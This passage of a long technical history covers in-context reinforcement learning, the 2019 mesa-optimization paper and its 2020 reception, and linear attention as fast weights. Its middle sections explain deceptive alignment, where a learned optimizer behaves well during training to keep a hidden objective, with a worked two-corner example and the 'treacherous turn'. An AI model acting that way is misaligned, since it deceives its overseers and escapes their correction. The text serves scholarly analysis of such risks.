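Later researchers replaced recurrent networks with transformers, which use stored keys and values instead of a hidden state. They usually call this *in-context reinforcement learning*. In *From Memories to Maps*, Fang and Rajan (2025) trained a small transformer to find rewards in grids and branching mazes. The transformer received a record of another program's exploration, then a current position, and learned to predict the best action from there.

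In this training, unlike that of RL², the outer loop supplies correct actions instead of rewards. Ortega and colleagues had shown that imitating an expert who knows the task can lead to Thompson sampling. In the bandit with probabilities of 75% and 25%, an agent trained this way would learn that, after a first win on the left arm, the expert chooses that arm in three tasks out of four. If the agent chose its actions with the same frequencies as the expert, it would pull the left arm 75% of the time, whereas an agent trained to earn the most reward would always pull it.

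In new grids, the transformer did almost as well as possible once the record included a single reward. It also took shortcuts, often through places missing from the record, in over 60% of tests, compared with 2% for random choices. Two versions of Q-learning, a standard model-free method, did worse even with more experience. Fang and Rajan expected this gap because the Q-learning agents had no previous training on similar grids.

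Fang and Rajan then examined the transformer's internal workings, which the two-step experiment with rooms A and B could not reveal. They found that the transformer calculated intermediate results while processing the record, stored them alongside the individual memories, and retrieved them when it chose an action. This was neither standard model-free learning nor standard model-based planning. The main analysis covers the best of five trained models.

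Over long periods, a transformer's growing store of keys and values takes up a lot of memory. Zhao, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Transformer Context Compression for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, calculated how much of this context is needed to reproduce temporal-difference learning, a standard method that corrects each prediction of future reward using the next reward and the next prediction. If a single linear rule reads the predictions from the context, the minimum context size for reproducing the method exactly equals the number of independent directions in which its updates can move the predictions. The context can be much smaller if an approximation is enough. In one task, a context accurate to within 0.01 took up 88.7% less space than the summary of past experience that temporal-difference learning requires.

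## Mesa-optimization and its reception, 2016 to 2021

The designers of the 2016 meta-reinforcement learning agents wanted them to learn within a task. In the same years, AI safety researchers were discussing the risk that training might produce an unintended optimizer inside a system, and that this optimizer might pursue a goal of its own.

### From daemons to mesa-optimizers

LessWrong Wiki's *Optimization daemons* traces a similar idea to a message Wei Dai posted to the SL4 mailing list on 31 December 2003. The fullest early statement is Eliezer Yudkowsky's Arbital article *Optimization daemons*, which the wiki dates to about 2016. Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses "daemon" to mean an optimizer that forms when some other process optimizes a system hard enough. His main example is natural selection, which produced humans. He also imagines an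 advanced AI that heavily optimizes one of its own components, until a process inside that component takes over and maximizes something that used to correlate with the amount of available memory.

Yudkowsky wanted at least one of four conditions to hold wherever a powerful AI applied optimization:

- The optimization is reliably too weak to create a daemon.
- The system under optimization is too limited to contain one.
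- The AI understands the problem well enough to avoid creating one.
- The AI creates only subordinate systems that share all its goals and safety properties.

He thought that all systems of the time seemed to meet the first condition, though perhaps no one could reliably know that they did. His example of the second was networks with three layers, no recurrent connections and fewer than a trillion neurons. This example excludes recurrent networks, which had been learning in their activations since 2001.

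Jessica Taylor, then at MIRI, wrote two posts on daemons in 2017, and Paul Christiano asked in 2018 whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem could contain one. In June 2019, Hubinger and colleagues replaced the term with "mesa-optimizer". They thought "daemon" was misleading because it came out of discussions about humans and evolution and made the phenomenon sound too human. They chose the prefix "mesa", which they give as the Greek for "below", to contrast with "meta". A meta-optimizer sits one level above the ordinary training process, and a mesa-optimizer sits one level below it. The Alignment Forum's *mesa optimization* page lists "inner optimizer" and "optimization daemons" as earlier names for the same concept.

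### What counts as an optimizer

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer as a system that internally searches through a set of possibilities, such as outputs, plans or strategies, for those that score well on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". Gradient descent qualifies because it searches through possible weights for those with a low loss. A program that compares plans and picks the best one also qualifies.

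A system can produce good results without being an optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle very effectively, but the search that led to its shape took place in the designer's head. Similarly, training optimizes a typical image classifier for accuracy, but the classifier does not optimize anything itself.

The training process is the *base optimizer*, and what it selects for is the *base objective*. If training produces a network that is itself an optimizer, that network is a *mesa-optimizer*, and the criterion it uses to rank its options is the *mesa-objective*. Programmers write the base objective but not the mesa-objective, which is one that led to good results in training. Hubinger and colleagues also distinguish the mesa-objective from the *behavioural objective*, which an observer would infer from the system's actions. Even a bottle cap has a trivial behavioural objective,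 which is to behave like a bottle cap.

These definitions lead to the paper's two questions: when do learned models optimize, and what do they optimize for?

### When training might produce an optimizer

The paper's main argument is that varied environments favour search. Training can give a network rules that work across all the situations in training, but the training effort must then be spread over all of them. A network that searches can concentrate on the situation at hand, including one that never came up in training.

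Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a small model. They measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining candidates. Suppose that an environment contains N kinds of situation, each needing a completely different strategy, and that training can apply P bits of optimization. It uses f(x) of them to build a network that can apply x bits of its own to any situation, and divides the rest equally among the N situations. The total for each situation is then

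(P − f(x))/N + x

Suppose, for illustration, that P is 10,000 and f(x) = x². With two kinds of situation, the best choice of x is 1, and each situation receives about 5,000 bits, almost all from training. With 100 kinds, the best choice is 50, and each situation receives 125 bits, 75 from training and 50 from the network's own search. If the network did no searching, each would receive 100.

The model assumes that building a search procedure takes the same effort however varied the environment is. The paper concedes in a footnote that this is only roughly true. Effective search usually relies on knowledge of the problem, and many problems that are very hard in general become easy when they have a special structure. The model also assumes that one search procedure suits situations whose solutions have nothing in common. Schmidhuber and colleagues had argued in 1997 that learning to learn works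 only when tasks are related, so much of the argument depends on this assumption.

Hubinger and colleagues discuss several other influences:

- **Simplicity.** Listing every turn in one long maze takes more space than describing a general method for solving mazes. Training that favours short descriptions might therefore produce a general maze solver, even from a single maze.
- **Predicting people.** People often optimize, so a system that predicts them may need machinery that it can also use to optimize.
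- **Memory.** A network that can store intermediate results has more time for a complex search. Recurrent networks are a simple example.
- **Limits on computing time.** These work against mesa-optimizers, because they favour rules that training has worked out in advance.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" also suggests restricting each system to narrow tasks, or building a search procedure into it by hand so that training is less likely to create another. Gradient descent may not find a search procedure even when one would be useful, because it improves a network in small steps and a half-finished search procedure may be of no use.

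Chess became a test case for the argument. The best programs of the time combined a trained network with a hand-written search through possible moves. Hubinger and colleagues thought that a network trained to play well without the hand-written part would plausibly have to learn a similar search. Sceptics replied in online discussions that, with sufficient capacity and training, a large collection of learned rules of thumb might be enough. One participant answered with an artificial game in which players take turns adding a letter to a string, and a cryptographic function scrambles the result after each turn. The first bit of the string after ten turns decides who wins. The scrambling leaves no visible pattern for rules of thumb to use, so a player has to try out the possible continuations. The sceptic accepted the example but still held that rules of thumb might be enough for realistic tasks,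 while admitting to having no definition of "realistic".

### What it might optimize for

If training produces an optimizer, its objective can differ from what people want in two ways. *Outer alignment* is the problem of making the base objective match the programmers' intentions. *Inner alignment* is the problem of making the mesa-objective match the base objective, and it remains even when the reward perfectly describes the intended task.

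The best-known example in the paper is an agent that learns to find its way through mazes. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching a door, and every door in training is red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. The agent then enters new mazes, where the doors are blue and some other objects are red. If it goes to the blue doors, it is *robustly aligned*. If it goes to the red objects, it was only *pseudo-aligned*, because its objective agreed with the base objective on the training data but not elsewhere. It might also wander without reaching anything, which would be an ordinary failure to generalize.

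Most of the failures in earlier work on learned learning algorithms were losses of competence. The LSTM optimizer of 2016 and VeLO, for example, both lost some of their ability to train networks when the networks were unfamiliar. The agent that heads for red objects still navigates as well as ever, so its mistake would be more dangerous in a powerful system.

More varied training data would distinguish doors from red objects, but data alone may not determine which objective an agent learns. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a button that turns on a lamp after ten seconds. An agent whose objective is light and an agent whose objective is pressing buttons will both press as often as they can. The data distinguish the two objectives, because the reward arrives with the light and not with the press, but training selects agents by their behaviour, which is the same in both cases.

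The paper describes three forms of pseudo-alignment. In *proxy alignment*, the system pursues something that was correlated with the base objective in training. For example, a robot that maximizes the dust in its vacuum cleaner will clean the floor until it discovers that it can vacuum the soil from a potted plant instead. In *approximate alignment*, the network cannot represent the base objective exactly. In *suboptimality alignment*, a mistake makes a misaligned system behave well. For example, a robot whose objective is to minimize the amount of matter in existence might clean because its model of the world wrongly represents dirt as disappearing for good, and it would stop cleaning if that model improved.

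The most alarming form of pseudo-alignment is *deceptive alignment*, in which a system does well on the base objective only because this protects a different objective of its own. Hubinger and colleagues give three conditions for it. The system must have an objective that extends beyond the next weight update, have some model of what training is selecting for, and expect the threat of modification to end. In their example, an agent goes through two training episodes and then three episodes with fixed weights. Training rewards it for reaching corner A, but its own objective is to reach corner B as many times as possible. If it goes to B during training, an update changes its objective to A, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in both training episodes, it keeps its objective and can reach B in the other three. This resembles the "treacherous turn" in Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*,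 in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and stops once it is strong enough. Hubinger and colleagues also explain how ordinary training could lead to such behaviour.

They call their work "still only speculative" and state that no machine learning system of the time produced dangerous mesa-optimizers. The example with the two corners assumes an agent that already has the wrong objective and knows its training schedule. It shows why such an agent would hide its objective, but not how likely training is to create one.

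### How the paper relates itself to earlier work

At the start of their paper, Hubinger and colleagues set aside learned optimizers, such as the LSTM of Andrychowicz and colleagues, as "meta-optimization". They study optimization that arises as a means to some other task. However, in a footnote they cite the same LSTM, together with RL², as proof that recurrent networks can learn optimization algorithms.

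"Risks from Learned Optimization" gives more attention to meta-reinforcement learning. Its related-work section describes the agents of Wang and colleagues and Duan and colleagues, and calls this research "the closest to producing mesa-optimizers of any existing machine learning research". It reports that the researchers "claim" to have produced networks with their own learning or optimization procedures, but does not endorse the claim.

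Hubinger and colleagues wrote that a network able to keep information from one episode to the next, and so to learn over a longer period, was "currently completely hypothetical". RL² already did this within a single maze, although the statement still holds for memory that lasts across tasks. Even the limited form matters to their argument, because they suggest that memory across episodes could help a deceptive system work out the base objective before training corrects the system's own objective.

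Hubinger and colleagues list 35 references, of which only three are on meta-learning: Andrychowicz and colleagues, Duan and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues, all from 2016. They omit the earlier work on the subject by Schmidhuber, Bengio, Chalmers, and Cotter and Conwell, as well as the LSTM experiments of 2001 and all work on fast weights. Their few references from before 2016 concern other matters, such as a 1997 decision problem about an absent-minded driver and Yudkowsky's 2008 proposal for measuring optimization. The closest to meta-learning is a 2014 paper on neural Turing machines, which are networks with an external memory. Hubinger and colleagues cite it as an example of a design that can express many kinds of computation.

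The older literature was easy to find through Andrychowicz and colleagues and Wang and colleagues, who had both drawn on it. Cotter and Conwell's proof about fixed-weight networks and Chalmers's tests with varied training tasks would have strengthened the paper's answer to its first question. The older work would have helped less with the second question, because these researchers mostly asked how well an inner learner worked and seldom what it was optimizing for.

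### The dispute of 2020

People argued about the link to meta-reinforcement learning the following year. Adam Scholl wrote a forum post about an interview with Matt Botvinick, the director of neuroscience research at DeepMind and a co-author of the dopamine theory. Botvinick had described the appearance of an inner learning algorithm as almost magical, but also as unavoidable in any system that has memory and learns by reinforcement on a series of related tasks. Scholl read this as a fairly clear example of mesa-optimization and as tentative evidence that training tends strongly to produce it. He ended the post by expressing alarm, and it became one of the most popular on the forum.

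Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that the result was "extremely basic RL theory". An agent that plays the video game Pong has to look at the ball before deciding how to move, and an agent that plays a bandit has to look at which levers have paid out before deciding which one to pull. In both cases, a good strategy depends on what the agent has observed, and reinforcement learning tends to find good strategies. Shah argued that people call the bandit player's behaviour "learning" only because researchers had already written learning algorithms for bandits. In his view, anyone who knew the theory should have expected the result and had no reason to change their mind about mesa-optimization.

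Shah distinguished two possible meanings of "mesa-optimization". If it means that a network's weights encode a search algorithm, the experiments provide almost no evidence for it, because they measured only behaviour. If it means that a trained agent learns without changing its weights, every intelligent agent produced by reinforcement learning will do it, so a bandit experiment adds nothing.

Another participant suggested that the agent might be following a simple rule, such as usually choosing whichever picture had given the most reward recently. Gwern, an essayist who writes on machine learning, replied that such a rule would be worse than what the agents had learned, and pointed to Bayesian accounts by Ortega and colleagues, among others. Gwern also quoted a 2002 work by Duff which, 14 years before the experiments, had already described computing an ideal learning strategy in advance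 as "compiling" it, so that it can be "loaded" into an agent.

Hubinger agreed with Shah that nothing in the results was new. He added that they did not reveal the internal structure of the networks and so were not really evidence about mesa-optimization. He argued that inner learning appears because the outer loop can learn from an action only after the agent has taken it, so if choosing a good action already requires learning, the network has to do that learning itself. Another researcher objected that an outer loop can in principle update the weights after every step.

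Scholl replied that the DeepMind team had published machine learning research before, so it was odd that a result this elementary had surprised them. Shah conceded that this counted against his view that the result would be obvious to experts. Scholl also pointed out that Wang and colleagues had run an experiment to distinguish model-free from model-based learning and had found the model-based pattern, which sounds like planning and hence like search. He found it hard to imagine how RL²'s agent could find its way out of new mazes without something that deserved to be called search. Finally, Hubinger's own paper had called these systems the closest thing to mesa-optimizers, and Scholl doubted that the closest existing example could provide no evidence about the phenomenon.

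The argument from planning is the weakest of these, because the model-based pattern does not prove that an agent plans. The last question is harder to dismiss. A system can resemble a mesa-optimizer without being one, and a result that everyone should have expected does not make mesa-optimizers more likely. But people who had not worked through the theory learned something from the result. One reader, who at first thought learning with frozen weights was "crazy", became less sure after Shah's comment and decided the result was evidence only for people who had not known enough to predict it.

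Scholl also joked about being a "search panpsychist", someone who sees search everywhere. Shah replied that, on such a broad view, any generally intelligent agent trained by reinforcement learning would be a mesa-optimizer by definition. By then they agreed that the agents learned in their activations, but they still disagreed about how much the word "search" should cover.

### Search and control

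Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, had objected to the definition of an optimizer soon after it appeared. Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019) divides optimization into two types. A *selection* process, such as gradient descent, can try many options, evaluate each one and keep the best, and only the final choice matters. A *control* process gets only one attempt, and every step counts. A heat-seeking missile, for example, follows a single path and corrects it as information comes in.

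Hubinger and colleagues had counted only selection as optimization. Demski agreed that bottle caps were nothing to worry about, but noted that the definition also leaves out thermostats, plants and perhaps guided missiles. A missile may model where its target is and steer towards it by a formula, without comparing alternatives. Selection and control can also occur together. A chess program has only one chance to play each game well, which makes it a controller, but it chooses each move by searching through many possible moves.

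Bandit problems are Demski's main example of a borderline case. Demski classified them as control because the player receives the result of every pull and cannot take it back. They still resemble selection, because the levers never change and trying one does not affect what the others will pay. By this account, the trained agents of 2016 were good controllers, but the experiments did not settle whether any selection took place inside them.

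Demski returned to the distinction in the 2020 dispute and applied it to learned systems, separating *mesa-search* from *mesa-control*. Many people considered mesa-control less worrying. A network without search must get its effective strategies from training, and it is hard to see why training would store them for a goal it never rewarded. A network that searches could work out such strategies by itself.

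Demski doubted that this was much comfort, because learning while in use may have a similar effect. He described a continuum from recognizing a familiar task, which keeps a system close to what it did in training, to learning a new one on the spot, which may take it well beyond that. Looking at the ball in Pong is near the recognition end, and Demski saw no reason why more capable systems should not move towards the learning end. He conceded that the bandit results were only a small piece of evidence, but this reasoning made him consider inner alignment problems much more likely than before.

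Hubinger and colleagues had themselves expressed doubt about search in a footnote. They wrote that their real concern was optimization towards a coherent but unsafe objective. They assumed that search would produce coherent objectives, but admitted that it was unclear whether search was necessary or sufficient for this. Even humans, the theory's leading example of mesa-optimizers, may not meet the definition on a strict reading, because nobody has identified a part of the brain that holds an explicit objective and ranks options by it.

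The paper's authors later differed in how much they emphasized search. In comments collected under *All of Vlad Mikulik's Comments + Replies*, Mikulik, who also led the 2020 comparison of trained and ideal agents, recommended a companion post he had written. More than a year after writing it, he still thought it helped that the post played down the mechanism of optimization. Hubinger, interviewed for the podcast AXRP (2021), still described the inner model as "trying to do some search". But he presented the difference between the training loss and the objective the model learns to follow as one of the paper's main distinctions, and this difference does not depend on how the model pursues its objective.

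### Which claims were new

The table compares the paper's main claims with earlier work.

| Claim | Status in 2019 | Relation to earlier work |
|---|---|---|
| A trained network can run a learning procedure that nobody wrote | Already established | Cotter and Conwell proved that fixed weights are enough, and the 2001 experiments produced examples by training |
| A learned procedure may stop working outside its training conditions | Already established | Chalmers's single-task rules failed on new tasks, and the 2016 LSTM optimizer failed on ReLU networks |
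| Varied tasks favour a general inner procedure | Partly established | Chalmers showed this for learning rules; the argument about search was new |
| An inner optimizer can appear without anyone intending it | Stated earlier in other words | Arbital described it as a daemon; Ortega and colleagues argued in 2019 that meta-learning can begin spontaneously |
| The inner optimizer's objective may differ from that of the process that created it | Stated earlier in other words | Arbital made this central, with humans as the example |
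| Inner alignment is a separate problem from outer alignment, and a system can keep its competence while pursuing the wrong objective | New as a systematic account | Arbital described the danger but did not analyse its forms |
| A learned optimizer may hide its objective until training is over | New as an argument about training | Bostrom had described the behaviour; the 2019 paper set out conditions under which training could lead to it |

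Gwern's essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes a similar structure in different terms. A slow "outer" loss, such as bankruptcy or death, trains and restrains a fast "inner" loss, which makes better use of limited experience but may be misguided. The essay draws on companies, living organisms and meta-learning, so the idea of two levels with different objectives also appeared outside discussions of daemons.

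"Rediscovery" describes most of the table poorly, because it means finding something again without knowing that others had found it before. Hubinger and colleagues took the inner learner from the papers of 2016 and did not claim to have discovered it, though they did not follow those papers' references back to 1990. They cited Yudkowsky's article for the idea of an inner optimizer with its own objective, and explained why they were changing its terminology. The word fits some of the paper's readers better, especially those who were surprised in 2020 to learn that a network could keep learning after its weights were frozen.

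The part of the 2019 paper most likely to be new is its sustained argument that a learned optimizer's objective may differ from the trainer's and stay hidden during training. Earlier work contains only fragments of this argument. Schmidhuber would not let his self-modifying network change the measure of its own errors, and his success-story system could postpone the checks on its changes. But he and his colleagues did not describe a system that performs well in order to protect a goal of its own. This part of the 2019 paper was also the furthest from any experiment, since the researchers knew of no system that met all three of their conditions for deceptive alignment.

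## Linear attention as fast weights, 2016 to 2026

Hubinger and colleagues cited no work on fast weights in 2019, and the leading networks of the time did not appear to use fast weights. A transformer keeps a growing store of keys and values, while a fast weight programmer keeps one matrix of fixed size and updates it. Between 2016 and 2021, three groups worked out that removing the softmax from attention turns a transformer into a fast weight programmer.

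### The equivalence

Attention computes V softmax(Kᵀq) from stored keys K, stored values V and a query q. Without the softmax, the multiplications can be grouped in either of two ways:

V(Kᵀq) = (VKᵀ)q

On the left, the network compares the query with every stored key and adds up the values in proportion to the scores. On the right, it first combines all the keys and values into one matrix, which is a sum of outer products:

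VKᵀ = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + v₃k₃ᵀ + …

Each new pair adds one term to this sum, as in the outer product rule of 1991. The network can therefore discard the pair and keep only the matrix.

The earlier example stored the value 3 under the key (1, 0) and the value 5 under the key (0.6, 0.8), which gave the fast weight memory (6, 4). For the query (1, 0), attention without the softmax gives the two keys scores of 1 and 0.6, so its output is 3 × 1 + 5 × 0.6 = 6. The fast weight memory also returns 6 instead of the stored value, 3.

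Ba and colleagues published a version of this algebra in 2016. Their network stored its past hidden states in a matrix of decaying fast weights, and they showed that reading this matrix is "exactly equivalent" to attending to those states, with less weight on older ones. They used this result to avoid building the matrix, because their sequences had fewer steps than the hidden state had units and it was more efficient to store the states themselves. In one test, the network read a series of letters paired with digits, then had to recall the digit for one letter. With 20 hidden units it was wrong 1.8% of the time, compared with 60.8% for an LSTM. With 100 units, neither made any errors, so the fast weights helped mainly when the hidden state was too small for the task.

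Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020), in *Transformers are RNNs*, used the algebra in the opposite direction, to replace the transformer's growing store with a matrix. They applied a simple function φ to each key and query, which keeps the scores positive, and divided by the total score so that the shares still add up to one. The network needs only two running sums:

S = Σ v φ(k)ᵀ and z = Σ φ(k), with the output Sφ(q) / (z · φ(q))

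This is called *linear attention* because its total computation grows in proportion to the length of the input, while that of ordinary attention grows with the square of the length. If keys and values have 128 numbers each and φ keeps that size, S always has 16,384 numbers. A store of separate keys and values reaches that size after 64 items. Katharopoulos and colleagues reported generating very long sequences up to 4,000 times as fast as a standard transformer.

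Schlag and colleagues then described the running sum S as equivalent to Schmidhuber's 1991 update "apart from normalisation", meaning the division by the total score. The 1991 system also squashed its weights and had no separate query. According to Irie and Gershman, later versions of linear attention dropped the division because it proved unnecessary, which brought them closer to the 1991 system. They also note that the algebra is older than either field. In 1964, Aizerman and colleagues used it to show that a perceptron, an early neural network, can work either from a set of weights or from comparisons with stored examples.

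### What the softmax adds

The equivalence does not cover the standard transformer, which uses a softmax. Irie and Gershman point out that without the softmax, a store of every key and value is no more powerful than a matrix of fixed size. The softmax lets the network pick out one memory from a large store.

In the example, the softmax turns the scores of 1 and 0.6 into shares of about 60% and 40%, so the output is 3.80 instead of 3. Training can reduce this error by making the keys and queries longer, which increases the scores. If the scores were 10 and 6, the first key's share would be 98% and the output would be 3.04. Without the softmax, multiplying the scores by ten would only multiply the output by ten. Katharopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that no finite matrix can reproduce the softmax exactly, because φ would need infinitely many outputs.

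*Local Linear Attention* (2025) describes the difference between linear and softmax attention in statistical terms. Linear attention is *parametric* because it summarizes all the key-value pairs in a fixed number of coefficients, as a straight line summarizes a set of points. Softmax attention is *non-parametric* because it keeps the pairs and averages those closest to the query.

Schlag and colleagues measured how many associations the matrix could store by training networks to store between 20 and 600 random associations and then recall one. With keys of 64 dimensions, at most 64 of which can be at right angles, linear attention began to make errors at about 60 associations. With functions φ that expanded the keys to 128, 256 or 384 dimensions, errors began near those numbers of associations. Softmax attention did better than all of these, although it had difficulty learning the task fully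 with more than 500 keys.

### Correcting what is already stored

A network that reads long texts will exceed any such limit, so Schlag and colleagues wanted it to be able to replace old associations. Their *DeltaNet* uses the delta rule, which Chalmers's evolved learning rules had rediscovered in 1990:

W_new = W_old + β(v − W_old k)kᵀ

Here W_old k is the value the memory already returns for the key k. The slow weights compute a learning rate β for each input, so training determines how strongly each new item overwrites the stored value.

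In the same example with β = 1, storing 3 under the key (1, 0) gives the memory (3, 0). For the key (0.6, 0.8), this memory returns 1.8, which is 3.2 less than the new value of 5. The delta rule adds 3.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.92, 2.56), so the memory becomes (4.92, 2.56). This update makes the second key return exactly 5, but it also changes the result for the first key from 3 to 4.92. The outer product rule had larger errors on both keys, returning 6 for the first and 6.8 for the second.

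Repeating the pairs reduces the remaining error. After a second pass through both pairs in the same order, the first key returns 3.69, and after a third it returns 3.25. With more passes the memory approaches (3, 4), which returns both values exactly, but a text seldom repeats its contents this way.

Schlag and colleagues compared the models on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, by *perplexity*. A perplexity of 30 means the model is as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely words. In models with 40 million weights, perplexity was 38.3 with the outer product rule, 35.5 with the delta rule and 34.1 with softmax attention. With 90 million weights, it was 33.0, 31.5 and 29.6. Each head, or separate memory within a layer, had keys of only 16 or 32 dimensions for contexts of 256 or 384 words, so the memories were far over capacity.

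The difference was much larger when the memory carried over from one stretch of text to the next. The outer product version failed, with a perplexity above 260, while DeltaNet reached 29.4. Transformer-XL, a transformer designed for long texts, scored 65.5 with a memory of the same size and did better than DeltaNet only with a memory 16 times as large.

The delta rule was at first slow to train because each update depends on what the previous one left in memory, whereas plain outer products can be added in any order. *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length* (2024) gives a way to process many positions at once. Irie and Gershman explain that the general method for such layers splits the text into chunks and uses both the attention form and the equivalent fast-weight form. The network compares queries with keys within each chunk, as attention does, and carries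 only the matrix from one chunk to the next.

Other designs let the memory fade. RetNet multiplies the whole matrix by a constant slightly below 1 at every step, and Mamba2 computes this factor from the input. Fading gradually clears out all old material, while the delta rule replaces what is stored under a particular key. *Gated DeltaNet* does both. Irie and Gershman report that it beats DeltaNet at language modelling, but that fading hurt performance on some games in unpublished tests. More recent variants give the network finer control over its memory. *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* (2026) notes that RWKV-7 can use one key to remove information and another to insert it, and *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) separates erasing from writing.

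### Each rule as a step on a local loss

All these updates can also be read as learning if we treat the fast weights as a small model that should return the value v when given the key k. Each update rule is then one step of gradient descent on a *local loss*, which the layer computes from its own keys and values. The table follows Irie and Gershman for the first four rules. W is the matrix before the update, and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries.

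| Rule | New fast weights | Local loss | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer product | W + vkᵀ | −vᵀWk | Linear attention |
| Outer product with decay | λW + vkᵀ | −vᵀWk + ½(1−λ)‖W‖² | RetNet, Mamba2 |
| Delta rule | W + η(v − Wk)kᵀ | ½‖v − Wk‖² | DeltaNet |
| Gated delta rule | λW + η(v − λWk)kᵀ | ‖v − λWk‖²/(2λ) + (1−λ)‖W‖²/(2η) | Gated DeltaNet |
| Least squares | The W with the lowest loss | ½Σ‖v − Wk‖² over all pairs so far, plus a penalty on large weights | Mesa-layer, MesaNet |

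In the example, the outer product rule keeps adding even when the memory already returns the right value, because its loss keeps falling as the reading grows. The delta rule stops when the reading is correct, because its loss is then zero.

For any matrix that a rule adds to the memory, some local loss falls fastest in that direction, so finding such a loss shows little by itself. The outer product rule's loss is of this trivial kind. The squared losses are more informative because they specify what a correct memory would return.

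They also let us compare the rules as ways to solve one regression problem, finding the matrix that best maps all the keys so far to their values. *Preconditioned DeltaNet* (2026) describes linear attention as a single gradient step on the whole problem. In the example, that step takes an empty memory to (6, 4), but the solution is (3, 4). DeltaNet takes one step for each new pair. The paper's own method adjusts these steps to the curvature of the loss, while a design called DeltaProduct takes several steps per item.

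### Layers that train a small model

If the fast weights are a model in training, the model need not be a single matrix. Yu Sun and colleagues built on this idea in 2024 with the *test-time training layer*. The name comes from their earlier method of adapting a whole network to each test input. *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* (2026) sets out how such a layer processes one item:

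1. The slow weights turn the input into a key, a value and a query.
2. The small model receives the key, and the layer measures how far its output is from the value.
3. The layer changes the small model's weights, which are the fast weights, to reduce this error.
4. The updated small model receives the query, and its output becomes the layer's output.

The method is equivalent to DeltaNet when the small model is a single matrix and takes one gradient step per item. Sun and colleagues also used a small network with a hidden layer, which can store relationships that no single matrix can express. The inner loop runs during both training and use. As in MAML, the outer loop evaluates the system after the inner steps, so the slow weights learn to produce keys and values that make those steps useful.

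*Titans*, a design that Ali Behrouz, Peilin Zhong and Vahab Mirrokni introduced soon afterwards, adds momentum and weight decay, two features of ordinary optimizers. Momentum carries part of each change into the next, and weight decay makes the memory fade. *Nested Learning* (2025) extends the same view to entire systems, treating a network and its training as nested optimization problems, each with its own update rate.

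The layer is harder to run efficiently when its small model is nonlinear, because the updates no longer reduce to a running sum. Later designs therefore update the fast weights once per large chunk of text. Another approach, In-Place TTT, described in *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026), needs no new layers because it updates weight matrices that the transformer already has in its feed-forward layers. This makes the distinction between slow and fast weights less clear, since training sets a matrix that the input then modifies.

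Two papers from October 2026 changed where the memory is kept. In *Universal Test-Time Training*, all layers read from and write to the same fast weights instead of separate ones. In *Depth Memory*, the memory builds up across layers instead of across words. Each layer adds one key and value, and at any layer the memory holds the exact least-squares solution for the keys and values of all earlier layers.

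### Solving the inner problem exactly

Computing an exact solution at each position in a text is harder. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) proposed that ordinary transformers learn to approximate such solutions over many layers. They also designed a layer that computes the exact solution, which they called the *mesa-layer* after the mesa-optimizers of Hubinger and colleagues. DeltaNet, by comparison, is "hardwired" to take one gradient step per item.

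The mesa-layer keeps two matrices:

G = Σ vkᵀ and H = Σ kkᵀ, with the output GH⁻¹q

G is the usual outer product memory, and H records how the keys overlap. In the example, G is (6, 4) and H has the rows (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64). Multiplying the query (1, 0) by the inverse of H gives (1, −0.75), and the memory then returns 6 × 1 − 4 × 0.75 = 3. The query (0.6, 0.8) becomes (0, 1.25), which returns 4 × 1.25 = 5. Both readings are exact because the inverse of H removes the interference between the keys. Linear attention leaves H out, which amounts to assuming that the keys are at right angles.

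In practice the layer adds a small penalty to H, which keeps the inverse stable but makes the readings slightly inexact. The capacity limit also remains, so when there are more independent associations than dimensions, the layer finds the best compromise between them.

The 2023 version updated the inverse one item at a time, so it could not use the parallel processing that makes transformers quick to train. At 400 million weights it was ten times slower, and its perplexity was about 23% worse because it could not be trained with forgetting. *MesaNet* (von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues, 2025) solved both problems. Its layer lets G and H fade, and for each query it estimates H⁻¹q with the *conjugate gradient method*, which improves a guess step by step without computing the inverse. The part of each step that takes the most computation has the same form as linear attention, so existing fast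 programs can run it.

With no steps, the layer is ordinary linear attention with decay. With the 30 steps used in the main experiments, it needs roughly 30 times as many operations. The layer can also stop once its error is small enough, which cut the average to about nine steps without loss of quality. The computation per word then depends on how hard the inner problem is, whereas in a transformer it depends on how much text came before.

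Von Oswald and colleagues compared MesaNet with a transformer and several other designs. All the models had the same overall structure and were trained on the same data in the same order, with a learning rate tuned for each. The largest had a billion weights and trained on 50 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words. On average, MesaNet predicted text as well as the transformer, but it was better near the start of a passage and worse later, when there was more to remember. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on tasks that require finding a fact in the preceding text.

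| Model | 400 million weights | 1 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba2 | 32.2 | 37.7 |
| DeltaNet | 35.2 | 40.5 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 36.0 | 39.5 |
| MesaNet | 39.3 | 41.8 |
| Transformer limited to the last 1,024 tokens | 38.2 | 40.8 |
| Transformer | 50.0 | 52.3 |

An optimal linear memory scored one to seven points higher than the simpler rules but more than ten points lower than the transformer. Optimizing the inner loss better recovers little of the performance lost by removing the softmax and the growing store. On tasks that had to be learned from examples in the text, MesaNet beat the transformer at unscrambling words but did worse at translation.

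On many standard reasoning benchmarks, a transformer that could see only the last four tokens did about as well as the other models, so those benchmarks are poor tests of memory. All the models had trained on passages of 2,048 tokens. On passages of 32,000 tokens, the full transformer failed badly. MesaNet did well, but so did a transformer that could see only the last 1,024 tokens, so low error on a long text does not show that a model remembers the beginning of it.

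### Released models

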